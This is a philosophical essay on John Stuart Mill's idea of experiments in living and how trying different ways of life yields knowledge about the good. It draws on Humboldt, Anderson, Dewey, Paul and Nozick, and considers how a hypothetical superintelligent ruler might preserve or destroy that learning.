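# Experiments in living: learning what makes lives go well by trying different ways of life, and what a superintelligence would do to that learning

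## Mill's argument and what a superintelligent ruler would change

An experiment in living is a way of life that someone has tried and whose results can teach that person and others how good it is. A way of life here means a lasting pattern of work, family, belief, company and leisure, followed by one person or a group. The classic case for allowing such experiments is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Most of the book is about the limits of society's rightful power over its members, but in the third chapter Mill also makes a claim about knowledge. He writes that it is useful to have "different experiments of living", and that the worth of different modes of life should be "proved practically" by whoever cares to try them.

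On this view, a society that permits only one way of life makes its misfits unhappy and also loses its means of finding out whether that way is any good. Mill had in mind the pressure of Victorian opinion, but his argument applies equally to a still hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that arranges society to make people's lives go well.

### The argument, premise by premise

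Mill gets to experiments in living by way of free speech. In the chapter before, Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion as false assumes his own infallibility, and that nobody is entitled to the assumption. A devout Anglican in London would, but for an accident of birth, be just as devout a Confucian in Peking. People can correct their errors, but only through discussion and experience, and so they need to keep both going. Chapter III carries this over to conduct, with the proviso that the experimenter acts at his own risk. A man may print his opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor; he may not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Within that limit, what holds for doctrines holds for lives. Mill never numbers his steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

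1. People are fallible about the good. Any conception of the good, meaning a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living, may be false or only half true, however many people share it.
2. Some of the evidence about how good a life is comes only from somebody's living it.
3. People differ, so a life that suits one person may harm another.
4. Therefore a society that suppresses variety in ways of life destroys evidence about the good.

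"Destroys" is a fair word because if nobody lives a certain way, there are no results to recover, whereas a censored book may survive in somebody's drawer.

Mill holds that people can act on their beliefs even though they may be wrong. He distinguishes presuming an opinion true because it has survived every chance to refute it from assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. A town may build its schools and houses around the life it thinks best, but on Mill's account it goes wrong when it also gets rid of the people whose lives might have shown it to be mistaken.

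Mill's argument depends mostly on the claim that some evidence comes only from living, which he hardly defends in chapter III. The support for it is in his general philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he denied that anyone can know facts or duties ahead of observation and experience. He applied the same rule to pleasures. The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, so only people who have had both are qualified to judge. At twenty, Mill had fallen into despair on realising that success in all his projects would not make him happy, which gave him some reason to distrust judgments about a life made by people who had not lived it. Still, the premise is modest, because it requires only that somebody live the life, and everyone else can learn from that person's report.

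Mill's argument also depends on differences between people. If everyone were alike, society could give each way of life one fair trial and then assign the best one to everybody. Mill thinks this absurd. A man cannot get a pair of boots to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a warehouse to choose from, and Mill asks whether it is easier to fit him with a life. But the argument still needs people to be somewhat alike, because people who differed completely could learn nothing from one another's trials.

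In chapter IV, Mill considers the objection that gamblers, drunkards and idlers have always ruined themselves, and that after enough experience a society may treat such questions as settled. He gives two replies. The first is that a bad life lived in plain view shows its painful consequences, and so warns more people than it tempts. This seems optimistic, because the consequences often come late and in private. His second, better reply is that one can imagine a public that forbids only what universal experience has condemned, but no such public has ever existed, and real ones punish whatever differs from themselves. This reply depends on the character of the people in charge, so it would not apply to a ruler that really did consult the whole of human experience before forbidding anything.

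The conclusion also does not settle any policy, because the evidence a society loses may not have been worth the sacrifices needed to get it. Mill himself admits that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. A society could not license only those few and stop the rest, because nobody can identify them beforehand. Mill remarks that if unoriginal people could see what originality would do for them, it would not be originality. The experimenter also bears most of the harm from a failure, while everyone who comes later can adopt a success.

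### Custom, and Humboldt's "variety of situations"

Mill was more concerned with custom than with law. He thought that the law constrained people less in England than in most of Europe, but that public opinion perhaps constrained them more. Opinion is also harder to escape than law because it reaches further into the details of life. Mill thought custom had shaped people's wishes so thoroughly that they no longer wanted anything else, not that they had other wishes and suppressed them. This makes it especially hard to learn what is good, because the contentment of people who have never conceived of an alternative is weak evidence that they have found the best way to live.

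In *On Liberty*, Mill treats other people's customs as "presumptive evidence" of what their experience has taught them, and thinks a sensible person defers to them up to a point. But that experience may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may suit ordinary characters in ordinary circumstances and not someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. Mill also objects to following even a sound custom merely because it is the custom, since a person who does this makes no choice and so gets no practice in discerning or desiring what is best.

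Uniformity need not look like stagnation. The pressure of opinion, Mill observes, allows change "provided all change together", as when the fashion in dress turns over twice a year and everyone turns with it. A population that moves in step has novelty but nobody to compare itself with. (His own example of where uniformity leads is a China stationary for thousands of years. This is bad history, and the argument does not depend on it.)

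This worry goes back to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian statesman and linguist whom Mill quotes at the front of his book. According to the Online Library of Liberty's *Humboldt, Wilhelm von (1767-1835)*, Humboldt wrote his treatise on the limits of the state after discussions with a friend, Karl von Dalberg, who favoured the "enlightened" paternalism then common in Germany. So the argument began as a reply to the idea of a wise and kindly government. In *Of the Individual Man* (1792), a chapter of that treatise, Humboldt says the true end of a human being is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers. This requires both freedom and "a variety of situations", because uniform surroundings stunt even the freest person. He also describes a kind of oppression that places no restrictions on people but shapes their circumstances to match its own character. For example, in a town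 where every job is full time and every house suits a family of four, most people will end up living the same way, even though no other way of living is forbidden.

Mill, who read the 1854 English translation, thought this second condition was disappearing. People of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in different worlds, but now they read, heard and hoped for the same things. He approved of most of the causes, such as schooling, better communications and commerce.

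Humboldt was concerned with development rather than evidence. He thought each person can display only one of the possible perfections of human character at a time, and shares in the others through the company of people who have them. He says this works only if two people are similar enough for one to understand the other, but different enough to leave something to admire. Mill adopted this condition and gave it a second use. He says people generally first notice the imperfection of their own type when they see how another person differs from them.

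### Three defences of variety

The evidential argument is one of three defences of variety in the book, and Mill moves between them freely, sometimes within a paragraph. The second is that individuality is, in the words of chapter III's title, "one of the elements of well-being". Choosing a life exercises perception, judgement and self-control, and a person is better off for having exercised them, whatever he chose. Mill grants that someone might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using any of these powers, but he doubts what such a person would be worth as a human being. The third defence, for which the book is famous, is from freedom. Society may interfere with an adult only to prevent harm to others, and his own good is not a sufficient reason.

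The three need not go together. If a ruler assigned people to different ways of life by lot, the interference would be total, but the evidence would be excellent. In one respect it would be better than anything Mill's volunteers could supply, because chance rather than temperament would decide who lived how. If free people all happened to choose the same life, nobody would have wronged them, but they would learn nothing about the alternatives. If a guide were never wrong about what is good for anyone, people would have nothing to learn from experiments, but a person who followed the guide would still have chosen nothing for himself.

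The defence from freedom depends partly on claims about knowledge. Mill gives up any appeal to abstract right and argues from utility, in the broad sense of the permanent interests of people as progressive beings. His reasons for keeping society out of private conduct are largely about society's ignorance. He argues that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and that when the public does interfere, it probably interferes in the wrong place. A utilitarian who thought some authority knew better would have little reason to oppose its interference. The jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Gray, in *Mill*, ranks as by far the most formidable of Mill's nineteenth-century English critics, made this argument in 1873. Stephen was also a utilitarian, and he thought utilitarianism led naturally to authority and away from liberty.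 Mill could reply that the governments Stephen knew were not competent to make people happy, but that reply gets weaker as the ruler gets more competent.

### How variety turns into knowledge

Mill's remarks on how people learn from variety are scattered through the book, but together they describe four steps, of which variety is only the first. Different ways of life arise, people live them, they and others interpret the results, and the lessons spread.

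Suppose that in a town where every adult works full time until sixty-five, a dozen residents decide to work six months of the year and live on half the money. Somebody must want this life and some employer must be willing to hire for half a year, which are Humboldt's two conditions on a small scale. The dozen then have to live this way long enough to learn its effects, because the first winter off may feel like a holiday but the small pension arrives thirty years later. Even then, the results are hard to interpret. A half-year worker who reports that she is happy may be happy because the life is good, or because she was always frugal and would have been content anyway. Mill wrote that "very few facts are able to tell their own story", and he wanted open discussion to bring out what they meant. Finally, the neighbours hear about the experiment and some of them copy it, with changes.

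Learning stops if any one of these fails. If a town tolerates the half-year workers but nobody speaks to them, it learns no more from them than if it had driven them out. Mill wanted free scope for uncustomary things so that in time it might appear which of them were "fit to be converted into customs", but each new custom is one more that the next experimenter has to resist. He accepted this and concluded that a society needs a continuing supply of original people, partly to keep the reasons for its good customs from being forgotten.

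### The superintelligent ruler

A superintelligent ruler is an AI that is far more capable than any human and has final authority over how society is arranged. To use that authority to benefit people, it needs some account of what benefits them. Flourishing is the usual word for a life going well for the person living it, whatever that turns out to consist in. A model of flourishing is an explicit or learned account of it that the AI uses to score lives and choose its actions.

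Suppose the AI scores every resident of the town with the half-year workers out of 100 for health, income, friendship and reported satisfaction, then averages the scores. The half-year workers get 80, 30, 70 and 80, an average of 65. The full-time workers get 75, 75, 60 and 70, an average of 70. The AI therefore ranks full-time work as the better life, and adjusts rents, taxes and job offers until the half-year life disappears. If it had left out income, the half-year workers would have scored higher, at about 77 to 68. The decision about what to count, and how heavily, is itself a conception of the good, and it can be wrong in all the ways Mill thought a custom could be.

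Mill considers a case close to that of a superintelligent ruler in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He supposes away every practical obstacle to a good despotism and asks what would be left. His answer is one man of "superhuman mental activity" in charge of a "mentally passive people". He objects to the people's passivity, so the objection belongs with his defence of individuality as a part of well-being. Whether the despot would keep learning what is good for the people is a separate question.

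An advocate of such a ruler might also try to use an exception in *On Liberty*. Mill does not extend his principle to children or to what he calls "backward states of society", for which he thought an Akbar or a Charlemagne the best available government. (He worked for the East India Company for almost thirty-five years, and the exception suited its interests.) By Mill's own test, however, humanity would not stand to a superintelligence as a child does to a parent. The test is whether people can improve through conviction and persuasion, however much more intelligent their ruler may be.

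Power and knowledge would nonetheless change under a superintelligent ruler. Mill thought that nearly everyone wants to impose their own way of life on others, and that hardly anything stops them except inability. In his view, Europe stayed diverse because its classes and nations rarely succeeded for long in forcing everyone to live one way. A superintelligent ruler might well succeed, and without prohibiting anything, since it could shape people's circumstances in the way Humboldt described. If it also understood people's feelings and circumstances better than they did, much of Mill's reason for leaving them alone would no longer apply.

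A superintelligent ruler could stop people from learning what makes lives go well by steering everyone towards the ways of life its model rates highest. Other ways of life would die out, and if the model were wrong, there would be no alternatives left to compare against and discover the mistake.

A superintelligence could instead make experiments in living unnecessary. If it could work out how a life would go for a given person without anybody living it, people would not need to try different ways of life to learn which were good, and they could all live the same way without any loss of knowledge. Mill's wording is consistent with this, since he recommends experiments "while mankind are imperfect". Choosing for oneself would be as valuable as before, but the argument that experiments are needed as evidence would no longer hold.

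Or the ruler could keep many ways of life going, including some it rates low, and help people learn from all of them. Mill gave the state a similar job in his last chapter. He said it should be a "central depository" of experience from many trials and share the results so that each experimenter learns from the others, "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own". He wanted information gathered at the centre but power spread as widely as efficiency allowed, and his central body could do little more than advise local officers and make them follow the law. A superintelligent ruler has final authority by definition, so people could keep learning from other ways of life only as long as the ruler chose to leave those ways of life alone.

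## How living a life can test an idea of the good

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson supplied much of the missing defence for Mill's premise that living a life can give evidence about what is good. Her main example is Mill's youth. His father raised him on one conception of the good, and he lived by it until it failed him.

A conception of the good identifies some things as worth wanting and implies that a person who gets them, or at least spends her days pursuing them, will find her life worth living. Living by the conception can therefore test it. If someone does so sincerely and for long enough but finds her life empty, the conception may be wrong, but she may also be ill or unlucky, or may have pursued the right things badly. Scientists face the same difficulty when a prediction fails, since the fault could lie in the theory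 or in the apparatus. They look for the explanation that best fits everything that happened, and a person can do much the same with her own life.

### Mill's crisis

Mill tested Jeremy Bentham's conception of the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Bentham and Mill's father, James, thought that happiness consists in pleasure and that each person aims mainly at their own. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, Bentham also held that pleasures do not differ in quality and that the link between a pleasure and its object is arbitrary. On this view, nothing about poetry makes it more fitting to enjoy than pushpin, a children's game.

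James Mill combined this with a theory that people love or hate a thing because experience has attached pleasant or painful ideas to it. He concluded that a teacher should use praise and blame to attach pleasure to whatever benefits mankind, and he did this with his son. The son's upbringing was a thorough trial of the philosophy. *Mill on Ethics & Religion* quotes the younger Mill as finding "a religion" in Bentham's principle of utility. He admitted that for two or three years the usual description of a Benthamite as a "mere reasoning machine" was not altogether untrue of him.

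Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that from 1821 he had one object in life, to reform the world, and rested his whole happiness on it. He congratulated himself on the choice because a goal so large and distant could never be fully achieved. His despair at twenty began in the autumn of 1826, when he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about that instant, and realized he would not. The decisive event was an act of imagination, which is a little awkward for an argument about experience, but the answer surprised him, and he gave it after five years of living for those reforms.

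Mill went on working out of habit, and composed speeches that he could hardly remember afterwards. He tried to explain his condition using the theory he had learned from his father, which held that praise and blame create only artificial attachments. The habit of analysis wears these attachments away by separating ideas that merely happen to occur together, and Mill's education had made him analytical very early. He was left with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail". This is quite a good diagnosis, but it implied no cure. He still believed that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but believing this did not make him care.

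Mill began to improve by accident, while reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. In one scene the young Marmontel, whose father has just died, tells his family that he will take his father's place. It moved Mill to tears, and he concluded that he could still feel. Ordinary pleasures slowly came back, with relapses that sometimes lasted for months. In the worst period he had tried reading Byron, which made him worse because Byron's heroes were as tired of everything as he was. Music helped a little, until he began to worry that composers would run out of tunes.

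In the autumn of 1828 Mill read Wordsworth, and the poems relieved his depression. He had feared that if reformers succeeded in making everyone free and comfortable, the pleasures of life would fade for lack of struggle. The poems gave him a pleasure that did not depend on struggle and would grow richer with every improvement in people's condition. His habit of analysis was as strong as before, but it did not destroy this pleasure. So he had been wrong to think that analysis must destroy every feeling that education can cultivate.

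Mill concluded that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness, and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellect. He says he never doubted that happiness is the goal of life. Anderson draws a more radical conclusion than Mill does.

### Why counting pleasure is not enough

Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes Anderson's criterion. A conception of the good has to give a person a way of understanding herself that is compelling to her and "capable of explaining and resolving her predicament", which includes the reasons for both the crisis and the recovery. Schliesser remarks that this makes an experiment in living therapeutic as well as a source of knowledge, and very much a first-person affair. (Other writers use the phrase for experiments by whole groups.)

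Each part of the criterion rules out something that would otherwise count too easily as a success. Someone could be completely committed to a conception of the good and still be left miserable for reasons it cannot explain. Mill's diagnosis in the winter of 1826 explained a good deal but changed nothing. A drug might have lifted his mood within weeks, but he would have learned nothing from it about what to live for.

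A tally of Mill's pleasure would show it falling in 1826 and recovering over the next two years, but not why political reform stopped pleasing him or why Wordsworth's poetry helped him when Byron's had not. Anderson's explanation is that the higher pleasures are pleasurable recognitions of excellence, not simply sensations. Someone enjoys a poem as beautiful, or an action as noble, and the enjoyment depends on that judgment. A person who believed the poem was just one cause of pleasant feeling, replaceable by any other, could not enjoy it in this way.

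Bentham's theory is therefore what philosophers call self-effacing, meaning that anyone who wants the most pleasure would do better not to believe it. Anderson infers that a workable conception of the good needs ideas such as dignity, beauty and nobility, and that these can't be reduced to quantities of feeling. She treats them like the theoretical terms of a science. Physicists can't observe an electron directly, but they keep the concept because of what it explains.

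Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, considers a hedonist's rival account of Mill's crisis, in which Mill stopped enjoying the things he had wanted and luckily found others, much as a person loses a sweet tooth and acquires a taste for olives. Clark replies that Mill experienced the change as a liberation and as the discovery of needs that his education had neglected. That is true, but Mill's interpretation of his experience is part of what the hedonist disputes. Clark takes the crisis to support perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing one's human and individual capacities. So Mill, Anderson and Clark draw three different theories from the same few years of Mill's life. All three agree that Bentham's theory failed, and the case is much better evidence for this than for any particular successor.

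Even the failure may have a medical explanation. Mill says that he was in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked his question, and he had recently spent about a year editing a huge manuscript of Bentham's. He had also begun to recover before he read Wordsworth, and Wordsworth did not have the same effect on his friend Roebuck, who read the poems at Mill's urging but went on preferring Byron. Mill's account may also leave things out. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls Mill's *Autobiography* "notoriously guarded" and points out that Mill cut emotional passages about his father from the draft of 1853–54, which he wrote a quarter of a century after the events.

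### The verdict of people who know both

Mill's official test of value is the preference of those who have experienced both pleasures, and it avoids the weakness of a single case by drawing on many people's experience. In *Utilitarianism* he adds a stronger clause. A pleasure is superior in quality if competent judges prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying. *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* (Beaumont, 2021) examines this clause in detail. Mill had not taken a survey, but he was confident of the result. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life* (2020) quotes him calling it "an unquestionable fact" that such people markedly prefer the manner of existence that uses their higher faculties.

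The stronger clause conflicts with common preferences. In an example that Beaumont adapts from Anderson, one life has plenty of books and no dessert, another has plenty of dessert and no books, and a third has slightly fewer books than the first and as much dessert as the second. Many people would choose the third, but if no amount of dessert can make up for any loss of reading, they are making a mistake. Beaumont solves this by ranking whole modes of existence instead of single pleasures. The comparison is then between a life that includes reading and a life without the capacity for it, which makes Mill's claim much easier to believe.

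This suits experiments in living, because people try a whole way of life. It also makes competent judges scarce. Almost anyone can try two desserts, but few people have lived both as a monk and as the father of a family, and nobody has done both at the same age with the same past.

Some people who know both higher and lower pleasures choose the lower. Mill answered that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", which dies easily from neglect, so these people have lost the ability to judge. But if the only evidence that a judge has lost this ability is that he prefers the lower pleasure, no verdict could ever count against the higher ones. Clark defends Mill by comparing competent judges to an oil painter who can tell zinc white from flake white. On this view, the judges' training lets them perceive that poetry is better than pushpin, rather than their preferences making it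 so. However, anyone can test the painter with two unlabelled tubes of paint, and there is no equally good test of whether someone can perceive nobility.

### Dewey's hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) treated trial and error as the normal way to improve value judgments, without requiring a breakdown or a panel of judges. According to Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey distinguished valuing a thing from evaluating it. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream is valuing it. Someone who finds that ice cream gives her a stomach ache, and wonders whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind, is evaluating it.

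Her conclusion is a hypothesis that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences and that she will value them. The encyclopedia's rough version is "try it, you'll like it". She tests the hypothesis by acting on it and seeing how she responds to the results, including the side effects and any changes in her character. An ideal of how to live is a larger hypothesis of the same kind.

Such a hypothesis can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a full-time worker who rarely sees her children decides to work only half the year. She predicts that she will have more time with them, and that this will matter to her more than the lost income. Even if she is right about the time, she might be wrong about how much it matters to her. A study of time use could test the first prediction, but only her own response to the new life can test the second.

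Dewey judged a solution good if it dealt with the problem at hand better than the other solutions people had imagined or tried. So even a well-confirmed way of life is only provisionally the best, since nobody knows how untried alternatives would turn out.

### Experiences that cannot be valued beforehand

The half-year worker has at least a rough idea of what she is predicting. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people facing some of life's largest choices do not have even a rough idea. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. The *Transformative Experience* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or goals. Paul thinks becoming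 a parent is usually both. Paul (2019) also imagines a person invited to become a vampire, who can know everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like.

This is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. Its expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so it is worth taking. Someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot do this calculation, because the value of having the child depends largely on what the experience is like, which she does not yet know. She also does not know whether she will still want the same things afterward.

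Critics think Paul exaggerates the ignorance. Harman argues that somebody who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood, and Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination can use babysitting as a starting point for imagining it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be rational to look, so a person can know that something is good without knowing what it is like. Paul answers that someone who chooses on this basis is relying on other people's valuations and not choosing authentically.

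The box supports Mill's evidential argument even if Paul is right about authenticity, because it shows how people can learn the results of a life they have not lived and could not picture. Moss points to a limit. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who does not know which group she will be in cannot simply take the odds to be one half. Other people's reports about their lives are useful to someone only so far as she knows she resembles those people, which is also Mill's point about boots.

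If Paul is even partly right, Mill's premise holds, because for some ways of life nothing can substitute for somebody trying them first. But the first person to try one can't make the kind of well-founded prediction Dewey describes, because she is still finding out what there is to predict.

### Means and ends

A reader commenting on Schliesser's essay made the familiar objection that what the good is, whether everyone's happiness or obedience to God, is a matter of principle, and that trial and error can show only how to achieve it. On this view, a trial could show that living on half-pay is an excellent way to get time with one's children, but not that such time is worth having.

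To show how living a life can test an idea of the good, Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, imagines a politician, Diane, who enters politics eager for office and finds the life intolerable. The backbiting dispirits her, raising money makes her feel compromised, and her victories in the legislature feel hollow. She stops believing that a political career is worthwhile for her, and she stops wanting one. Anderson notes that millions of committed Communists in Eastern Europe went through something similar when they found out what life under Communism was like.

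For Anderson, a mental state can be evidence only if it represents the world as being a certain way, is independent of the belief it supports or undermines, and can be corrected by the facts. Diane's dismay presents political life as bad, and it came despite everything she had hoped and believed. It can also be corrected. Her ally Sharon argues that one of the victories that seemed hollow has shifted the whole debate, and a few more years may show whether Sharon is right.

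Anderson makes an exception for feelings dulled by drugs or depression. That exception weakens Mill's dejection in 1826 as evidence about what is good, though it applies less to the pleasures of his recovery.

Philosophers also often object that no statement about what ought to be follows logically from statements about what is. Anderson replies that no scientific theory follows logically from observations either, yet nobody concludes that observations are irrelevant to science. Dewey also rejects the objection, but by denying that people fix their ends before they consider the means. For example, a walker heading for a lake comes to a deep ditch, where the only log long enough to cross it is narrow, and she has poor balance. Working out what it would take to reach the lake leaves her with little desire to go there.

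Experiments in living can teach people about their final ends as well as the means to them. Diane did not know that contentment mattered more to her than office until she held office. A critic can say that she wanted contentment all along, and that the walker wanted safety, so that each merely discovered a bad means to a fixed end. Dewey concedes part of this, because anyone deliberating has to hold some things dear without questioning them at that moment. But even if Diane's end was fixed, she learned what it was by holding office.

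### Circular standards

A monk who judges his life by its closeness to God and a banker who judges hers by the money she has made may both conclude that their lives are going well. Anderson's criterion seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because it requires a conception of the good to be compelling to the person whose predicament it explains. A sect can explain any member's unhappiness as a lack of faith and prescribe more devotion, and some of its members will feel better.

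However, people can use a standard and still fail to meet it, as Mill did with the standard he had absorbed from Bentham in childhood. Anderson's 2004 paper gives a more ordinary example from research on divorce. Some psychologists saw divorce as a trauma and looked for damage. Abigail Stewart and her colleagues saw it as a loss but also as a possible opportunity for growth, so they asked people how they felt about the changes in their lives. Seventy percent of the women judged that their personalities had improved. Many had lower incomes than before but were pleased with their finances because they now controlled the money themselves.

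Both ideas of divorce reflected values, but neither guaranteed that the research would support it. The women could have told Stewart's team that they had not grown at all. Anderson criticizes the psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who thought that divorce scars children for life, for drawing her cases from a clinic, where people who had coped well would seldom turn up.

Anderson therefore rules out values that "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". The sect's values do this, because its members could not have any experience that would count against its teaching. In a later lecture, *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson applies a similar idea to whole societies, with examples from the abolition of slavery. We can judge whether a change in a society's norms was progress, without simply assuming our own standard, by looking at how the change came about. If it came about through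 learning or reducing bias, that is a reason to trust the outcome.

This answers the charge that every way of life is bound to pass its own test, but it does not rank the ways of life that pass honestly. Internal tests are better at eliminating bad lives than at choosing among good ones. If the monk and the banker have both been open to disappointment for thirty years and neither has been disappointed, their lives give no reason to put one above the other.

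### The changed judge

A banker who became a monk can compare the two lives from experience, but his verdict is hard to interpret. Ten years in a monastery may have taught him that the life is good, or may have turned him into someone who likes monasteries. Paul's argument makes this problem worse, because the experiences that only insiders understand are often the ones that change what insiders want.

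Suppose a woman without children rates parenthood at 40 out of 100 and her present life at 60. If she has a child, she will rate parenthood at 90; otherwise her ratings will stay the same. She will therefore be glad of her choice either way. Pettigrew's proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that she take a weighted average of her present and future selves' ratings. With weight w on her present self, parenthood scores 40w + 90(1 − w), which is more than the 60 for staying childless whenever w is less than 0.6.

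The answer therefore depends on how much each self counts, and she cannot learn that from being a parent. Paul objects that this treats a future self like a stranger whose interests one must balance against one's own. The sum also assumes that the 90 and the 40 are on the same scale. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult.

No one can judge a way of life neutrally, because anyone it has not changed does not really know it. But some of the people it has changed are more credible judges than others. A person's judgment is more credible if it went against what she had hoped, as Diane's did, or if people who moved in the opposite direction describe both lives similarly. It is also more credible if she can still say what she used to value in her old life.

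Mill's change of view does well by this last standard. He kept his powers of analysis and most of his politics, and he could now explain why his old view had attracted him and why it had failed. He could not have explained the effect of Wordsworth's poetry on him while he held the old view. Anderson's criterion gives weight to this kind of asymmetry, which a simple comparison of his satisfaction before and after would not capture.

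The woman choosing whether to have a child may find no such asymmetry, because both of her possible future selves can explain themselves well. Her experience as a parent would be good evidence that parenthood is good for the person she became, but it would not show that she had been wrong to be content without it.

### If values are objective, and if they depend on attitudes

If some things are good for people whether or not anybody wants them, a person's response to a life is like a reading on an instrument. Clark's competent judges fit this view, since their preferences are evidence of value and do not create it. Beaumont similarly distinguishes the conditions under which one pleasure is better than another from those under which people are justified in believing that it is. Experiments in living still matter on this view, but their results can mislead everybody at once, because a whole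 population could be content with lives that are going badly. Somebody who believes in objective values must also explain why human feelings should track them at all, and the study of Mill's life alone does not provide that explanation. There may also be ways to learn what is good other than lived experience.

On the alternative view, what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes, usually the ones she would have after experience and reflection. Dewey was close to this position. He held that value judgments can be true or false in a practical sense, but Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, stresses that he did not believe in a separate realm of moral facts. People can still be wrong about value on this view, because they can be wrong, as Diane was, about what they would care about once they had experienced a way of life. Experiments are pointless only on the crudest version,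 in which whatever a person wants at the moment is good for her, so she has nothing to find out.

If values depend on attitudes, one person's discovery is evidence for others only to the extent that they would respond as she did, and Roebuck did not respond as Mill did. It also becomes harder to tell discovery from invention, because a life that changes someone's attitudes may create the value she then reports. Anyone who wanted to skip the trial would have to predict how she would respond after that life had changed her. Dewey doubted that there was a final answer to predict, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live.

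## Why many ways of life must be tried, and how lessons spread

Wordsworth's poems helped Mill but did little for his friend Roebuck. Someone who knew only one of these cases would expect too much or too little of poetry. Any single trial of a way of life has the same weakness, because the result depends on the way of life, the person and luck, and we can't separate their effects from one result.

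Suppose that half-year work would go well for 70 percent of the people in a town and full-time work for 60 percent. If one person tries each, the chance that the half-year worker does well and the full-time worker does badly is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent. The chance of the opposite is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. The rest of the time both do well or both do badly, and nobody learns which life is better. Even with a hundred people living each way, more of the full-time workers than the half-year workers would do well about 6 percent of the time.

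It is better for different people in the town to try different lives in the same decades than for everybody to try one life after another. The pension takes thirty years to arrive, so trying ten ways of life in turn would take three centuries. By then wages and medicine would have changed so much that nobody could fairly compare the tenth result with the first. If everybody lived the same way, a bad choice would also harm the whole town at once.

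### From private lives to shared rules

Anderson's main example is one man's life, but much of what people want to know about how to live concerns how they get on with one another, which nobody can test alone. For example, if a hundred residents work only in summer, somebody has to staff the clinic in winter, and the full-time workers may ask why people who choose to earn half as much should pay only half as much towards the school.

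*Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (Muldoon 2015) extends Mill's argument to arrangements of this kind. In passages that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon says that larger experiments can explore conceptions of the right as well as of the good, the right meaning roughly the rules on which people with different aims can live together. Such experiments can also help people discover why their existing arrangement works so well.

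Muldoon argues against theories of public reason, on which a society justifies its rules by finding reasons that its members share. He would justify a political culture by people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else, so that justification comes from "iterated discovery" and never quite finishes. He reads Mill as holding that a society is on firmer ground when fewer people share the same conception of the good. Agreement usually counts in favour of a rule, but it counts for more when it comes from people who think differently. The town's winter rota has passed several tests if it satisfies monks, parents and night-shift nurses, but in effect only one if everyone who approves of it thinks alike.

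Being able to try alternatives is worth little if nobody does, and some rules cannot be tried by a few people on their own. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) gives an example from the 1960s. University students who wanted new rules of sexual morality could start living by them, but they could not do the same with property rules without retreating to a commune, because property rules work only if the neighbours follow them too.

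### Filters and blueprints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick wanted people to be free to found any kind of community, including communes, and to leave them. His book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. In the last chapter he recommends this state to utopians. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and the reader's parents, and finds it incredible that one kind of life is best for all of them. He then grants that one is, for the sake of argument, and asks how anyone would find out what the best society was.

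Nozick distinguishes two ways of finding a good society. With a design device, people work out the best society in advance and build everything to that pattern. He pictures cavemen meeting to work out the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. With a filter device, people start with many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. This takes less knowledge than design, because they only have to recognise what they want to avoid. For example, many people can tell within a month that their job is a bad one, even if they could not have described a good job in advance.

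In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by trying them and then leaving or altering the ones they dislike. He expects this filter to improve with use. As the surviving communities get better, people refuse conditions they used to accept, and founders have better examples to work from. People also keep records, so they can revive a rejected way of life when circumstances change, which biological evolution cannot easily do with a lost mutation. Founders can design their own community in as much detail as they like, but Nozick insists that people must actually try the designs and that simulating them on a computer is not enough.

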